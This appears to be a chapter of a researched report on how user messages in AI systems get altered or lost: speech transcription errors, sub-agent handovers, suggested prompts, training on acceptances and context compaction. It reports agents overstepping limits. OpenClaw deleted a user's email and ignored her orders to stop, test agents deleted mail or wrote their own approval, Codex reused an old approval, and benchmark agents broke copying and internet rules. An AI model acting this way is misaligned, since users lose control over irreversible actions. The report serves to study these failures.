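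Earlier studies also found unsupported text in transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of transcripts contained such text, more often when the recording had long pauses, and that about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In 2025 Barański and colleagues tested a later version of Whisper on recordings with no speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them.

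Suppose Ruth's assistant asks aloud whether to email a report to all eleven people on her team. Of users who want it sent, 80 in 100 say "yes" while the microphone is on. Of those who don't, 1 in 100 says "yes" by mistake. A real "yes" is therefore 80 times as likely from a user who wants the report sent as from one who doesn't. If the speech recognizer also inserts a "yes" into 1% of the recordings that lack one, this likelihood ratio falls to about 40 for a transcribed "yes", and at 4% it falls to about 16. The assistant should therefore show Ruth what it heard and wait for her to confirm before it sends the email.

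Word error rate, the usual accuracy score, does not reveal any of this. It is the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words actually spoken, so an invented "yes" counts the same as an extra "the". Averages also hide differences between speakers. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services and found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, than for other speakers. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may do better. People with aphasia often have trouble typing as well, so they may depend on voice input.

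An auditor needs the audio because the text alone rarely shows that words were invented. The detector with the best overall score in Barański and colleagues' tests caught only 58.5% of the affected transcripts, and nearly half its alarms were false. Alongside the audio, the log should keep the recognizer's name and version, its original output with a time for each word, the tidied text, and any corrections the user made before sending. Even the original output may be incomplete, since Mei and colleagues found that some services drop filler words, word fragments or repetitions. If privacy rules forbid storing audio, the log can at least record when the microphone picked up speech, so that an auditor can spot a "yes" timed to a silent stretch.

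### Prompts that change before the model reads them

A tool can also change what a user types before the model receives it. If Ruth types "shorten the March report", a tool that improves prompts might turn this into "Shorten the March report to one page, in a friendly tone, for the whole sales team." The model receives the longer version as a user turn. Ruth never mentioned the team, but if the log keeps only what the model received, it will look as though she did. If this had been a suggested prompt, she would at least have seen the words and chosen them.

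Users of Claude Code can install add-ons called mods, which can attach text to a prompt when the user submits it. Since November 4, this text has stayed in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message (Anthropic, 2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that system messages normally outrank the user, and an add-on shouldn't. But a user turn can now mix the user's words with a program's. Five days later, another release let mods written by Claude turn on without asking the user in two of Claude Code's more permissive modes. In principle, Claude could therefore write a mod that adds text to the user's turn without anyone having approved it.

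The same November 9 release blocked a more direct way to send Claude words in the user's name. Claude can ask the user a question partway through a task, and developers can attach scripts, called hooks, that run after such a step. In cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook could replace the user's answer before Claude read it. Claude now reads the original answer.

A record of who pressed "send" doesn't establish who wrote the message. In the Cursor support thread *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a user found an internal notification in the box where they type. Cursor's staff explained that it had landed there by mistake and that the user could delete it. If the user had pressed Enter instead, a keystroke log would have recorded them sending the message, even though no person wrote it.

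A log of the user's messages should hold each message as the user sent it and mark which parts they typed, which they pasted and which the software inserted. It should then list every later change in order, with the text before and after and the name and version of the program responsible. An auditor can test the log by applying the recorded changes to the original text and comparing the result with what the model received. If the two don't match, something changed the message without leaving a record.

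### Instructions that pass through a lead agent

On large tasks, a lead agent often talks to the user and hands parts of the work to sub-agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts without the user's conversation. The lead agent writes it a task message, which appears where the user's first message would in an ordinary chat. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the lead passes on only this message, although the sub-agent may also load the project's standing instructions. Even when the user asks for a sub-agent by name, the user's message goes to the lead, which writes the sub-agent's prompt. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

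Suppose Ruth writes, "Get the email to the team ready, but don't send it until I've spoken to my colleague." The lead agent passes this on as "Prepare the March report email and send it to the team." The sub-agent follows its instructions and sends the email. The lead agent had dropped Ruth's condition, which was a side constraint (a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done), and the sub-agent could not have known about it. Anthropic's documentation warns of a milder version of this problem, in which some built-in sub-agents skip the project's instruction file. A user who wants one of them to ignore a certain folder has to ask the lead agent to say so in the task message.

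By default, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation. If each handover preserves a given condition 95% of the time, the condition reaches the third layer 86% of the time.

The lead agent must be able to assign work to sub-agents, but this doesn't entitle it to approve actions for the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent treats the lead's messages as directions for the task, but not as the user's answer to a permission prompt. Anthropic's *v2.1.166*, a June 2026 release of Claude Code, applied a similar rule between separate sessions. Messages relayed from another Claude session no longer carry the user's authority, and the receiving session refuses permission requests that arrive this way. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an independent analysis of 1,084 changelog entries, concludes that a message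 needs fields for where it came from and what it can authorize, in addition to its role and content.

A sub-agent can also pass mistakes back to the lead agent. For example, it might misread a file and report that "the user approved the deletion." Claude Code labels the returned report as the sub-agent's work and states that any approval in it does not carry the user's authority. It also puts a backslash into lines that imitate the start of a user's turn. These measures make the source clear to the lead agent, but they don't check whether the report is true, and the lead may summarize a false report when it answers the user.

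For each handover, the log should keep the user's original message, the lead's task message and a link between the two. It should also copy the user's conditions word for word into a separate field, so an auditor can check whether each one reached the sub-agent. Any approval should link to the human action behind it. Developers using Anthropic's tools already have some of this, since every message from a sub-agent carries the ID of the call that started it. But Claude Code deletes sub-agent transcripts after 30 days by default. If Ruth's colleague complains about the email five weeks later, the transcript of the sub-agent that sent it will probably be gone unless her company kept a copy.

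## What accepting a suggestion does and does not show

When a user accepts a suggested prompt, the model's words enter the user turn because the user saw them and pressed a key. The user did neither in the case of the invented "please commit" or a "yes" that a speech recognizer added to silence. Acceptance is therefore evidence about what the user wants, and an auditor needs to know how strong that evidence is.

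### How coding assistants predict the next prompt

After Claude responds, Claude Code can suggest what the user might type next, such as the next step of a request with several parts. The same model generates the suggestion through a short background request based on the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's current documentation, pressing Tab or the right arrow key puts the suggestion in the input box, and pressing Enter sends it. If the user starts typing instead, the suggestion disappears. If the user leaves many suggestions in a row unused, Claude Code makes fewer of them and shows a notice to "use one to bring them back". A user who likes having suggestions therefore has a small reason to accept one they don't much care about.

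The choice of keys matters because people are more likely to press one key by mistake than two. In March 2026, pressing Enter both accepted and sent a Claude Code suggestion, according to the Claude Code Digest (2026), an independent log of changes to the documentation. Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, has the same shortcut. Its *Followup Suggestions* lists Tab for filling in the text and Enter for accepting and submitting it at once. Verdent, another coding assistant, shows its predictions as one-click buttons. In April 2026, Qwen Code fixed a bug that let Shift+Tab accept a suggestion too. Acceptance counts from different products, or from one product before and after such a change, don't measure the same action.

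Qwen Code also filters out suggestions that don't sound like a user. It keeps only short single sentences, normally of 2 to 12 words, and rejects phrases typical of an assistant, such as "Let me...", and comments such as "looks good". One-word suggestions must be common commands, like "yes", "commit" or "push". These filters probably make the suggestions more useful, but they also remove clues to who wrote the message, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely on style more than on role labels. If the assistant's reply includes a tip about what to type, Qwen Code automatically extracts the suggested action, and the user can send it as their own turn with one press of Enter.

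Once sent, an accepted suggestion has the same words as it would if the user had typed it. Qwen Code's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists telemetry (data the software collects about its own use) for suggestions, but a program that later writes a summary or memory from the conversation alone won't have that data. Developers who run Claude Code from a script can have it output each suggestion as a separate message and compare it with what the user sends next. A match shows that the user could have accepted the suggestion, but they may have typed the same words themselves.

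Some software, such as Qwen Code, can start carrying out a suggestion before the user accepts it. In Qwen Code this option is experimental and off by default. If the model predicts that the user will ask for a bug fix, the agent can write the fix while the user reads its last response. It works on temporary copies of the files, and separate checks limit which tools it may use. The software applies the changes to the real files if the user accepts the suggestion, and aborts the work if they type something else. Qwen Code can also prepare the next suggestion when this work is finished, so the second guess depends on the first. If the first has a 70% chance of being what the user wants, and the second has a 70% chance when the first is right, both are right 49% of the time.

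The guess has no authority before the user presses the key, as long as the temporary copies stay separate. This is hard to get right. In one phase of reviews, Qwen Code's developers found and fixed more than 20 problems, including ways around the permission checks. An action with outside effects, such as sending an email, has no temporary copy and must wait until the user accepts the suggestion. The log should record when the work began and when the user accepted the suggestion. Otherwise an auditor may find work that started before the request that supposedly caused it.

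### How much a key press is worth

Suppose Ruth's assistant offers "Send it to the whole team" as a suggested reply, and it already puts the probability that she wants this at 0.70. When users want what a suggestion proposes, they accept it 90% of the time. When they would merely tolerate it, they accept it 50% of the time, because it is close enough and saves typing. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, so the odds become

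$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times 1.8=4.2,$$

which is a probability of 0.81. A typed request, with the earlier ratio of 9, would have raised it to 0.955. It would take nearly four acceptances to match one typed request, and they would have to be independent of one another, which repeated offers of the same suggestion are not.

The calculation assumes that everyone who doesn't want the suggestion would tolerate it. In practice some would object, and they would rarely accept:

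| What the user thinks of the suggestion | Probability before | Chance of accepting | Probability after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.832 |
| Would tolerate it | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.165 |
| Objects to it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

When a user accepts a suggestion, the assistant can nearly rule out that they objected to it, but there is still about a one in six chance that they merely tolerated it. Acceptance rates are therefore much more useful for finding bad suggestions than for learning what people prefer.

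Accidental key presses mainly make it harder to tell users who want a suggestion from users who object to it, a distinction that acceptance otherwise shows well. Without accidents, an acceptance is 18 times as likely from a user who wants the suggestion as from one who objects, and 1.8 times as likely as from one who tolerates it. If users accept 5% of suggestions by mistake, whatever they think of them, the first ratio falls to about 9 and the second only to 1.7.

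A refusal can be more informative than an acceptance. If Ruth reads the suggestion and rejects it, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 in the simpler example, and the assistant's belief drops from 0.70 to 0.32. But the software usually can't distinguish a refusal from a suggestion that nobody noticed. If users overlook 60% of suggestions, the ratio for an unused suggestion is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8, and the belief drops only to 0.65.

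These rates are invented for illustration. To measure the real ones, a developer needs to know what users wanted before they saw a suggestion. One way to find out is to withhold some suggestions at random and read what people type instead.

### Approving text that misstates one's opinion

Longer suggestions leave more room for a gap between what people accept and what they think. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for political opinions. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three propositions drawn at random from 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's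 own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this draft until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which paragraph they would use to explain their view to someone. Because the writers had finished their own paragraph first, the researchers could compare the AI draft with it.

The writers edited only 23% of the drafts, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is an unlikely explanation for their preference for the AI paragraphs, because they had already written their own. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

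Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs, without any mention of AI, and rated them on 29 qualities of the text and its writer. With AI assistance, the writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and slightly less open to changing their minds. Their paragraphs also seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. These figures include the writers' edits and leave out drafts that the writers liked less than their own paragraphs, so they describe text that people had been willing to use.

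The distortion was largest when the model had the least information from the writer. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had seen only the writer's rating. It was still 4.8 points when the model was given the writer's full paragraph to rewrite.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Many of the writers believed the AI paragraphs were better statements of what they thought, and the gain in clarity makes this plausible in some cases. But they did not welcome AI making their political stance seem more extreme. When asked if they were okay with this, their average answer was 35 on a scale where 50 means ambivalent.

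A change of 4.5 points is small for any single paragraph. It matters more in a large collection, because random errors cancel out as the collection grows, but an error in the same direction in most paragraphs does not. An analyst who used a million such drafts to estimate how extreme people's opinions are would still overestimate by about 4.5 points.

The AI text also affected what readers did. In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In a separate study of 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than the human ones. Both effects were largest where the AI had changed the reader's impression most. Where it had changed the impression little, the AI-assisted paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive.

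In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice before they edited the draft and again before they chose a paragraph. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make writing clearer, that it tends to make opinions seem more extreme, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often the writers edited the drafts or preferred them. A company therefore can't treat an acceptance as much stronger evidence just because the user saw a disclaimer first.

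With another 769 writers, the team tried to correct the drafts themselves. Without any correction, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In a more elaborate method, the AI wrote several versions, and models trained on the earlier readers' ratings predicted how extreme each would seem. The software then chose the version closest to how extreme the writer's own paragraph was likely to seem. This cut the distortion by more than half, to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The drop is probably because the corrected drafts made writers seem less confident and less clear than the uncorrected ones. A developer who chose between the two systems by acceptance rate would have kept the uncorrected one, even though it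 misrepresented writers more.

The survey participants had little at stake and might have checked a letter to an employer more carefully. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may distort opinions differently. A suggested prompt of 2 to 12 words is much easier to check than a paragraph, so we can't assume the 23% editing rate applies to coding assistants.

### When the suggestion changes the user's mind

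Röttger and colleagues measured how other people read the text, not whether using the AI had changed the writers' opinions. The difference matters to anyone correcting a record. Suppose 50 in 100 users, asked without any suggestion, would want their report sent to the whole team. The assistant suggests it, and 60 accept. If only 50 of the 100 say they want it when asked privately the next day, the acceptances overstated how many wanted it. If 60 say so, the acceptances match what people now want, but the suggestion has changed some of their minds.

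Asking users afterwards can reveal that an accepted suggestion misreported their view, but not that it changed their view, because their answers will then agree with the record. To detect a change, a researcher needs to know what users thought before they saw the suggestion, or what similar people who never saw it think.

Experiments have found that suggestions change people's minds. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant biased toward one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

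*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., Science Advances, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were closer to its position. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, had no effect.

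The suggestions shifted attitudes even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. An analyst who looked only at acceptance logs might conclude that the assistant hadn't influenced these people. Reading the suggestions explains only part of the effect, though, since the same suggestions had less influence when Williams-Ceci and colleagues presented them as static text.

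*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that working with a biased AI shifted people's own judgments of faces. This is harder to explain away than a change in survey answers, which people might make only to match what they have just written. Participants saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. On each trial, participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that chose "more sad" too often, and could then change theirs. Before they worked with the AI, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad. While they worked with it, this rose to 56.3% of their initial answers, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they weren't just copying it. Judging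 faces isn't the same as forming a preference, though, and the study also found that people's judgments improved when the AI was accurate.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then judged the suggested idea and built on it rather than coming up with their own. They still felt in full control because they could edit the text. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly.

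A log of typing cannot establish where an idea came from. If Ruth ignores a suggested reply and types "yes, let the whole team see it", the log will correctly mark every word as hers, but the idea may still have come from the assistant.

The writing assistants in these experiments were deliberately biased, so the results show how suggestions can influence people, but not how much ordinary suggestions usually do. An ordinary suggestion such as "Run the tests" contains no argument. But people tend to have firmer views about the death penalty than about who should receive a sales report, and a suggestion may have more influence when they hardly had a view to begin with.

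### Training a model on acceptances

The code editor Cursor uses acceptances to train the model behind its Tab feature, which predicts the programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a large record of what users accept and reject.

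They explain the training with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to suggest more.

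GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that a small model scored each Copilot suggestion on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous one. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they used a policy gradient method, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward:

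$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code and $a$ is what the model does, either showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. $\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a model with internal settings $\phi$ does $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward, and $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise. The formula holds only for choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

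The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted less often, which is a clear improvement for a code editor.

But the model learns about the user only through $R$, and in the simplified version $R$ depends only on whether the user accepted. Imagine two suggestions, with the acceptance rates from the table above. Suggestion A is exactly what 40% of users want, and the other 60% object to it. Nobody wants suggestion B, but everyone would tolerate it. Users accept A 39% of the time and B 50% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.14 for A and 0.25 for B, and training will favor B.

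The reward is also the same if the programmer pressed Tab by accident, deletes the code a minute later, or would have written something different without the suggestion. The penalty for a rejection is 0.25 whether the suggestion was wrong or the programmer was typing too fast to read it. This may do little harm while the model only completes code, since a tolerable line often works and the programmer can change it. It becomes a problem if someone later treats the same log as a record of how people like their code written.

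### Edits, reversals and work that users keep

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for learning from what users accept. Users are doing their own work, and a programmer who accepts bad code has to fix it or keep working with it, so they have much more at stake than a paid labeler comparing two responses. Users can also draw on knowledge no labeler would have, such as how their company's systems fit together.

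Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Echo* and use a stronger signal than the click. They trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud finally left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor and tracks how the programmer changes what lies between them. It treats that code as final once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Another language model then cuts the final code down to the piece that would have been useful at the moment of the suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% after the model was trained on these pieces.

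This method's advantage is that a correction contains information the model didn't have, whereas by clicking, a programmer can only approve or refuse what the model already wrote. But if the programmer accepts a suggestion and leaves it alone, the "final" code is the model's own text, and its value depends on how carefully the programmer checked it. Code that the programmer removes the next day still counts as final, because the software stopped tracking the code when they moved on. The main result is itself an acceptance rate, so it can't separate suggestions people want from those they tolerate.

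Each of the signals that a developer could collect has its own weakness:

| Signal | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Makes an objection unlikely | Users also accept what they merely tolerate, and press keys by mistake |
| Edit before sending | The user's own words for the part they changed | They may not have read the rest |
| Undo or later reversal | Strong evidence against the suggestion | Users must notice the problem, and some actions can't be undone |
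| Work kept for weeks | The user has had time to find faults | People keep things they have forgotten or that colleagues depend on |
| Same request typed with no suggestion on screen | The user's own words, with nothing to react to | Earlier suggestions may have shaped the request |

Later events can go into the same calculation as the acceptance. Suppose a user's acceptance of a suggestion has raised the probability that they wanted it from 0.70 to 0.81. Suppose also that after a month, users have kept 85% of the accepted suggestions they wanted and 60% of those they only tolerated. If this user has kept the suggestion, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.60 = 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.86. If the user has removed it, the ratio is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, and the probability falls to 0.61. That is below the original 0.70, so a system that recorded only the acceptance would have raised the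 probability when the combined evidence lowers it.

An edit can show more than either of these. If Ruth accepts "Send it to the whole team" and adds "except Daniel", the exception counts as much as anything else she typed. It also shows that she read the suggestion and thought about who was on the team, so the unchanged part is more likely to be what she wants. Correcting a comma would show much less. Using these differences requires a log of the suggestion as displayed, how long it was on screen, which key the user pressed, and the text they finally sent.

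For Ruth's email, the best of these signals would come too late, because she can't take the report back once eleven people have it. With the harm values assumed earlier, sending the email after a bare acceptance has an expected harm of 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, compared with 0.2 for asking first. Even after a typed request, the expected harm would be 0.9, so in both cases the assistant should show her the list of recipients and ask her to confirm.

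## Keeping the user's instructions when a conversation is summarized

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to show her the list of recipients before it emails anything to her team. The assistant can follow this rule only while it can still read it. On a long task, the software may replace her message with a model-written summary that leaves the rule out. Every statement in the summary may be true, but without her condition it describes a different request.

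### How compaction works

Compaction starts when a conversation reaches a set length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read. Anthropic's guide *Compaction* (as of May 2026) gives a default of 150,000 tokens, or roughly 110,000 English words. *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), an analysis of the code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that Codex starts compaction at 90% of the model's context window. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, 82.5% of Codex's compactions and 67% of Claude's began while the agent was working rather than when the user sent a message.

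The software then has a model, usually the one doing the task, write the summary. Anthropic's default prompt calls for whatever would help continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention conditions the user has set. Codex's prompt lists constraints and user preferences among the things to include. One of Anthropic's example prompts for developers gives the user's corrections top priority when the summary has to leave something out.

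Finally, the software replaces the older messages in the model's input with the summary, and the model continues. Products differ in which role they give the summary. Anthropic's service returns it as part of the assistant's response, and TanStack's *Compaction*, the documentation of a toolkit for web developers, also lists the assistant role as the default. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes software that connects Claude Code to other companies' models and puts the summary in the system prompt. When Codex runs a model from another company, it sends the summary as a user message.

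Under the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, the same sentence would have no authority in the first two products, more authority than the user's messages in the third, and the same authority as the user's messages in Codex. None of these roles fits well, because a summary mixes the user's conditions with the assistant's guesses. Codex does begin its summary by stating that another language model wrote it. It also uses this opening text to recognize old summaries, so that the next compaction doesn't save them as the user's messages.

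### The agent that stopped waiting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so big that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. OpenClaw began deleting her email. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

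This is Yue's own diagnosis. The loss of an older message could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored her orders to stop, which were new messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the first part of the incident. They gave a mailbox of 460 emails to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Compaction happened at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could finish, and used the same summarizing prompt as OpenClaw. Afterwards, a scripted user said only things like "Keep going."

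The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, that number fell to 13. The 100 sessions came from 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs. But the sessions with and without the reminder started from the same summaries and mailboxes, so the missing instruction probably accounts for more than half of the failures.

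The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction. In the other 47, the agent deleted no email, so a company that counted only complaints would miss most of the lost instructions.

In one session, a user asked an agent only for suggestions and told it to wait. The summary dropped the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user then told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. The model that wrote the summary had presented its own guess about the task as the user's request, and the agent had no other account to compare it with. The agent therefore interpreted "continue", which the user did write, in light of a request the user had never made.

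Even a summary that adds nothing false can mislead, because the agent may take a missing condition as a sign that the user set none. Suppose 30 in 100 people who ask an agent to tidy their inbox tell it to wait for approval. An agent that has read the whole conversation and found no such condition can be sure there isn't one. But if summaries keep the condition only a quarter of the time, as in this experiment, the probability that the user set one when the summary doesn't mention it is

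$$\frac{0.30\times 0.75}{0.30\times 0.75+0.70}=0.24.$$

An agent that treats the summary as a complete record would put this probability at zero.

The reminder also didn't always work. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email, much as Claude Code did in the cases Dwyer collected. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

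### Which words survive unchanged

A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping the user's messages word for word and summarizing only the rest. These messages often take up very little space. In the inbox experiment, the opening request was fewer than 50 words, and nearly all of the 100,000 tokens came from the emails.

The code change *feat: context compaction* describes an earlier version of Codex that carried over every previous user message along with the summary. By March 2026, Codex kept only the most recent user messages, up to 20,000 tokens, as Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) also reports. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, keeps the system messages and the original input, according to its *Compaction* documentation. Anthropic offers an option to keep the latest turns, regardless of who wrote them.

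| System | What stays word for word | Would an opening "don't act until I tell you to" survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service, by default | No earlier messages | Only if the summary repeats it |
| Anthropic's service, set to keep recent turns | The last few turns | Only if the summary repeats it, once the task is long |
| Codex (March 2026) | The user's latest messages, up to 20,000 tokens | Yes, until newer messages use up the allowance |
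| Inspect, when a model writes the summary | System messages and the original input | Yes |
| Claude Code | Rules in the project's main instruction file | Only if the summary repeats it or the user also put it in that file |

The last row reflects Anthropic's advice to keep lasting rules in a CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder. Rules in subfolders, or those that apply only to certain files, enter the conversation when Claude opens a matching file, and compaction then summarizes them with everything else.

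Software that keeps the user's words when it summarizes a conversation also needs to keep what they were answering. In July 2026, one Codex user reported setting a goal that required their approval after each stage. According to the report, Codex compacted the conversation, applied the previous stage's approval to the new stage, and kept working, although the user had sent no new message. This single report doesn't establish the cause, but Vaughan notes that Codex discards the assistant's earlier messages. Without the question that came before it, "Approved, go ahead" could apply to any stage. Software should therefore keep each approval attached to the exact action the user approved.

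### How often constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPact. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. They added each one to the first user message of long conversations involving ordinary chat, work with tools, or research. Most conversations were about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries were typically a few hundred. A language model then judged whether each summary still stated the constraint. On a sample of 50, its judgments all matched a human's.

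On average, the eight setups kept only 17% of the constraints. The two that used GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, averaged about half, although the researchers tested these on longer conversations and in fewer trials. The other six, which used smaller or openly available models or simply cut text, averaged about 6%. Even GPT-5.4-mini was unreliable, since with the same prompt it kept 98% of constraints in the research conversations but 6.7% in the chats.

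Summaries kept constraints slightly more often when users marked them as important, repeated them or stated them late in the conversation. Developers can also instruct the model to preserve every user constraint. On the chats, this instruction raised one model's retention from 1.3% to 24.8% and another's from 3.3% to 37.6%, but most of the constraints were still lost.

These constraints were artificial, and the researchers had made the long chats by joining many separate conversations on similar topics. So they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes. No system kept more than 28.6% of them.

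*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found far smaller losses in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, where the next summary preserved 81% of 269 constraints. Part of the difference may come from the models and the kinds of constraint. Salle and colleagues also used a looser standard. They counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it.

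The 81% is less reassuring when broken down by type of constraint. Summaries lost 6% of the constraints that described a feature to build, 36% of those about how the agent should work, and 37% of those about what it should leave alone. If Ruth's conversation followed the same pattern, the summary would probably keep "include a chart of March sales", and it would be about six times as likely to lose "don't email anyone yet" as to lose the chart instruction.

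### Why task scores hide the loss

Developers often judge a summarizing method by whether the agent still completes its task. Salle and colleagues measured task performance on three demanding benchmarks, in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch, or trained small language models. They set compaction to start at different lengths, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so some runs were compacted many more times than others. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on the research papers with late compaction but 0.38 with the earliest.

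Agents rebuilding a program had to follow three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary could not return in the next. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

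The scores stayed high because the agent could recover most of what it needed from its own files. If it forgot which parts of the program it had finished, it could look at the code, but the code contains no record that the user banned internet access. The score also counts only how many tests the finished program passes, and a copied program might pass more of them than an original one. Similarly, an assistant that ignored Ruth's instruction to wait would get full marks on a benchmark that checked only whether all eleven people on her team had received the report.

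This experiment doesn't show that losing the rules made the agents cheat, because the agents that broke the rules had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead have led agents to drop the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The inbox experiment is better evidence that a lost constraint can change what an agent does.

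### A separate list of constraints

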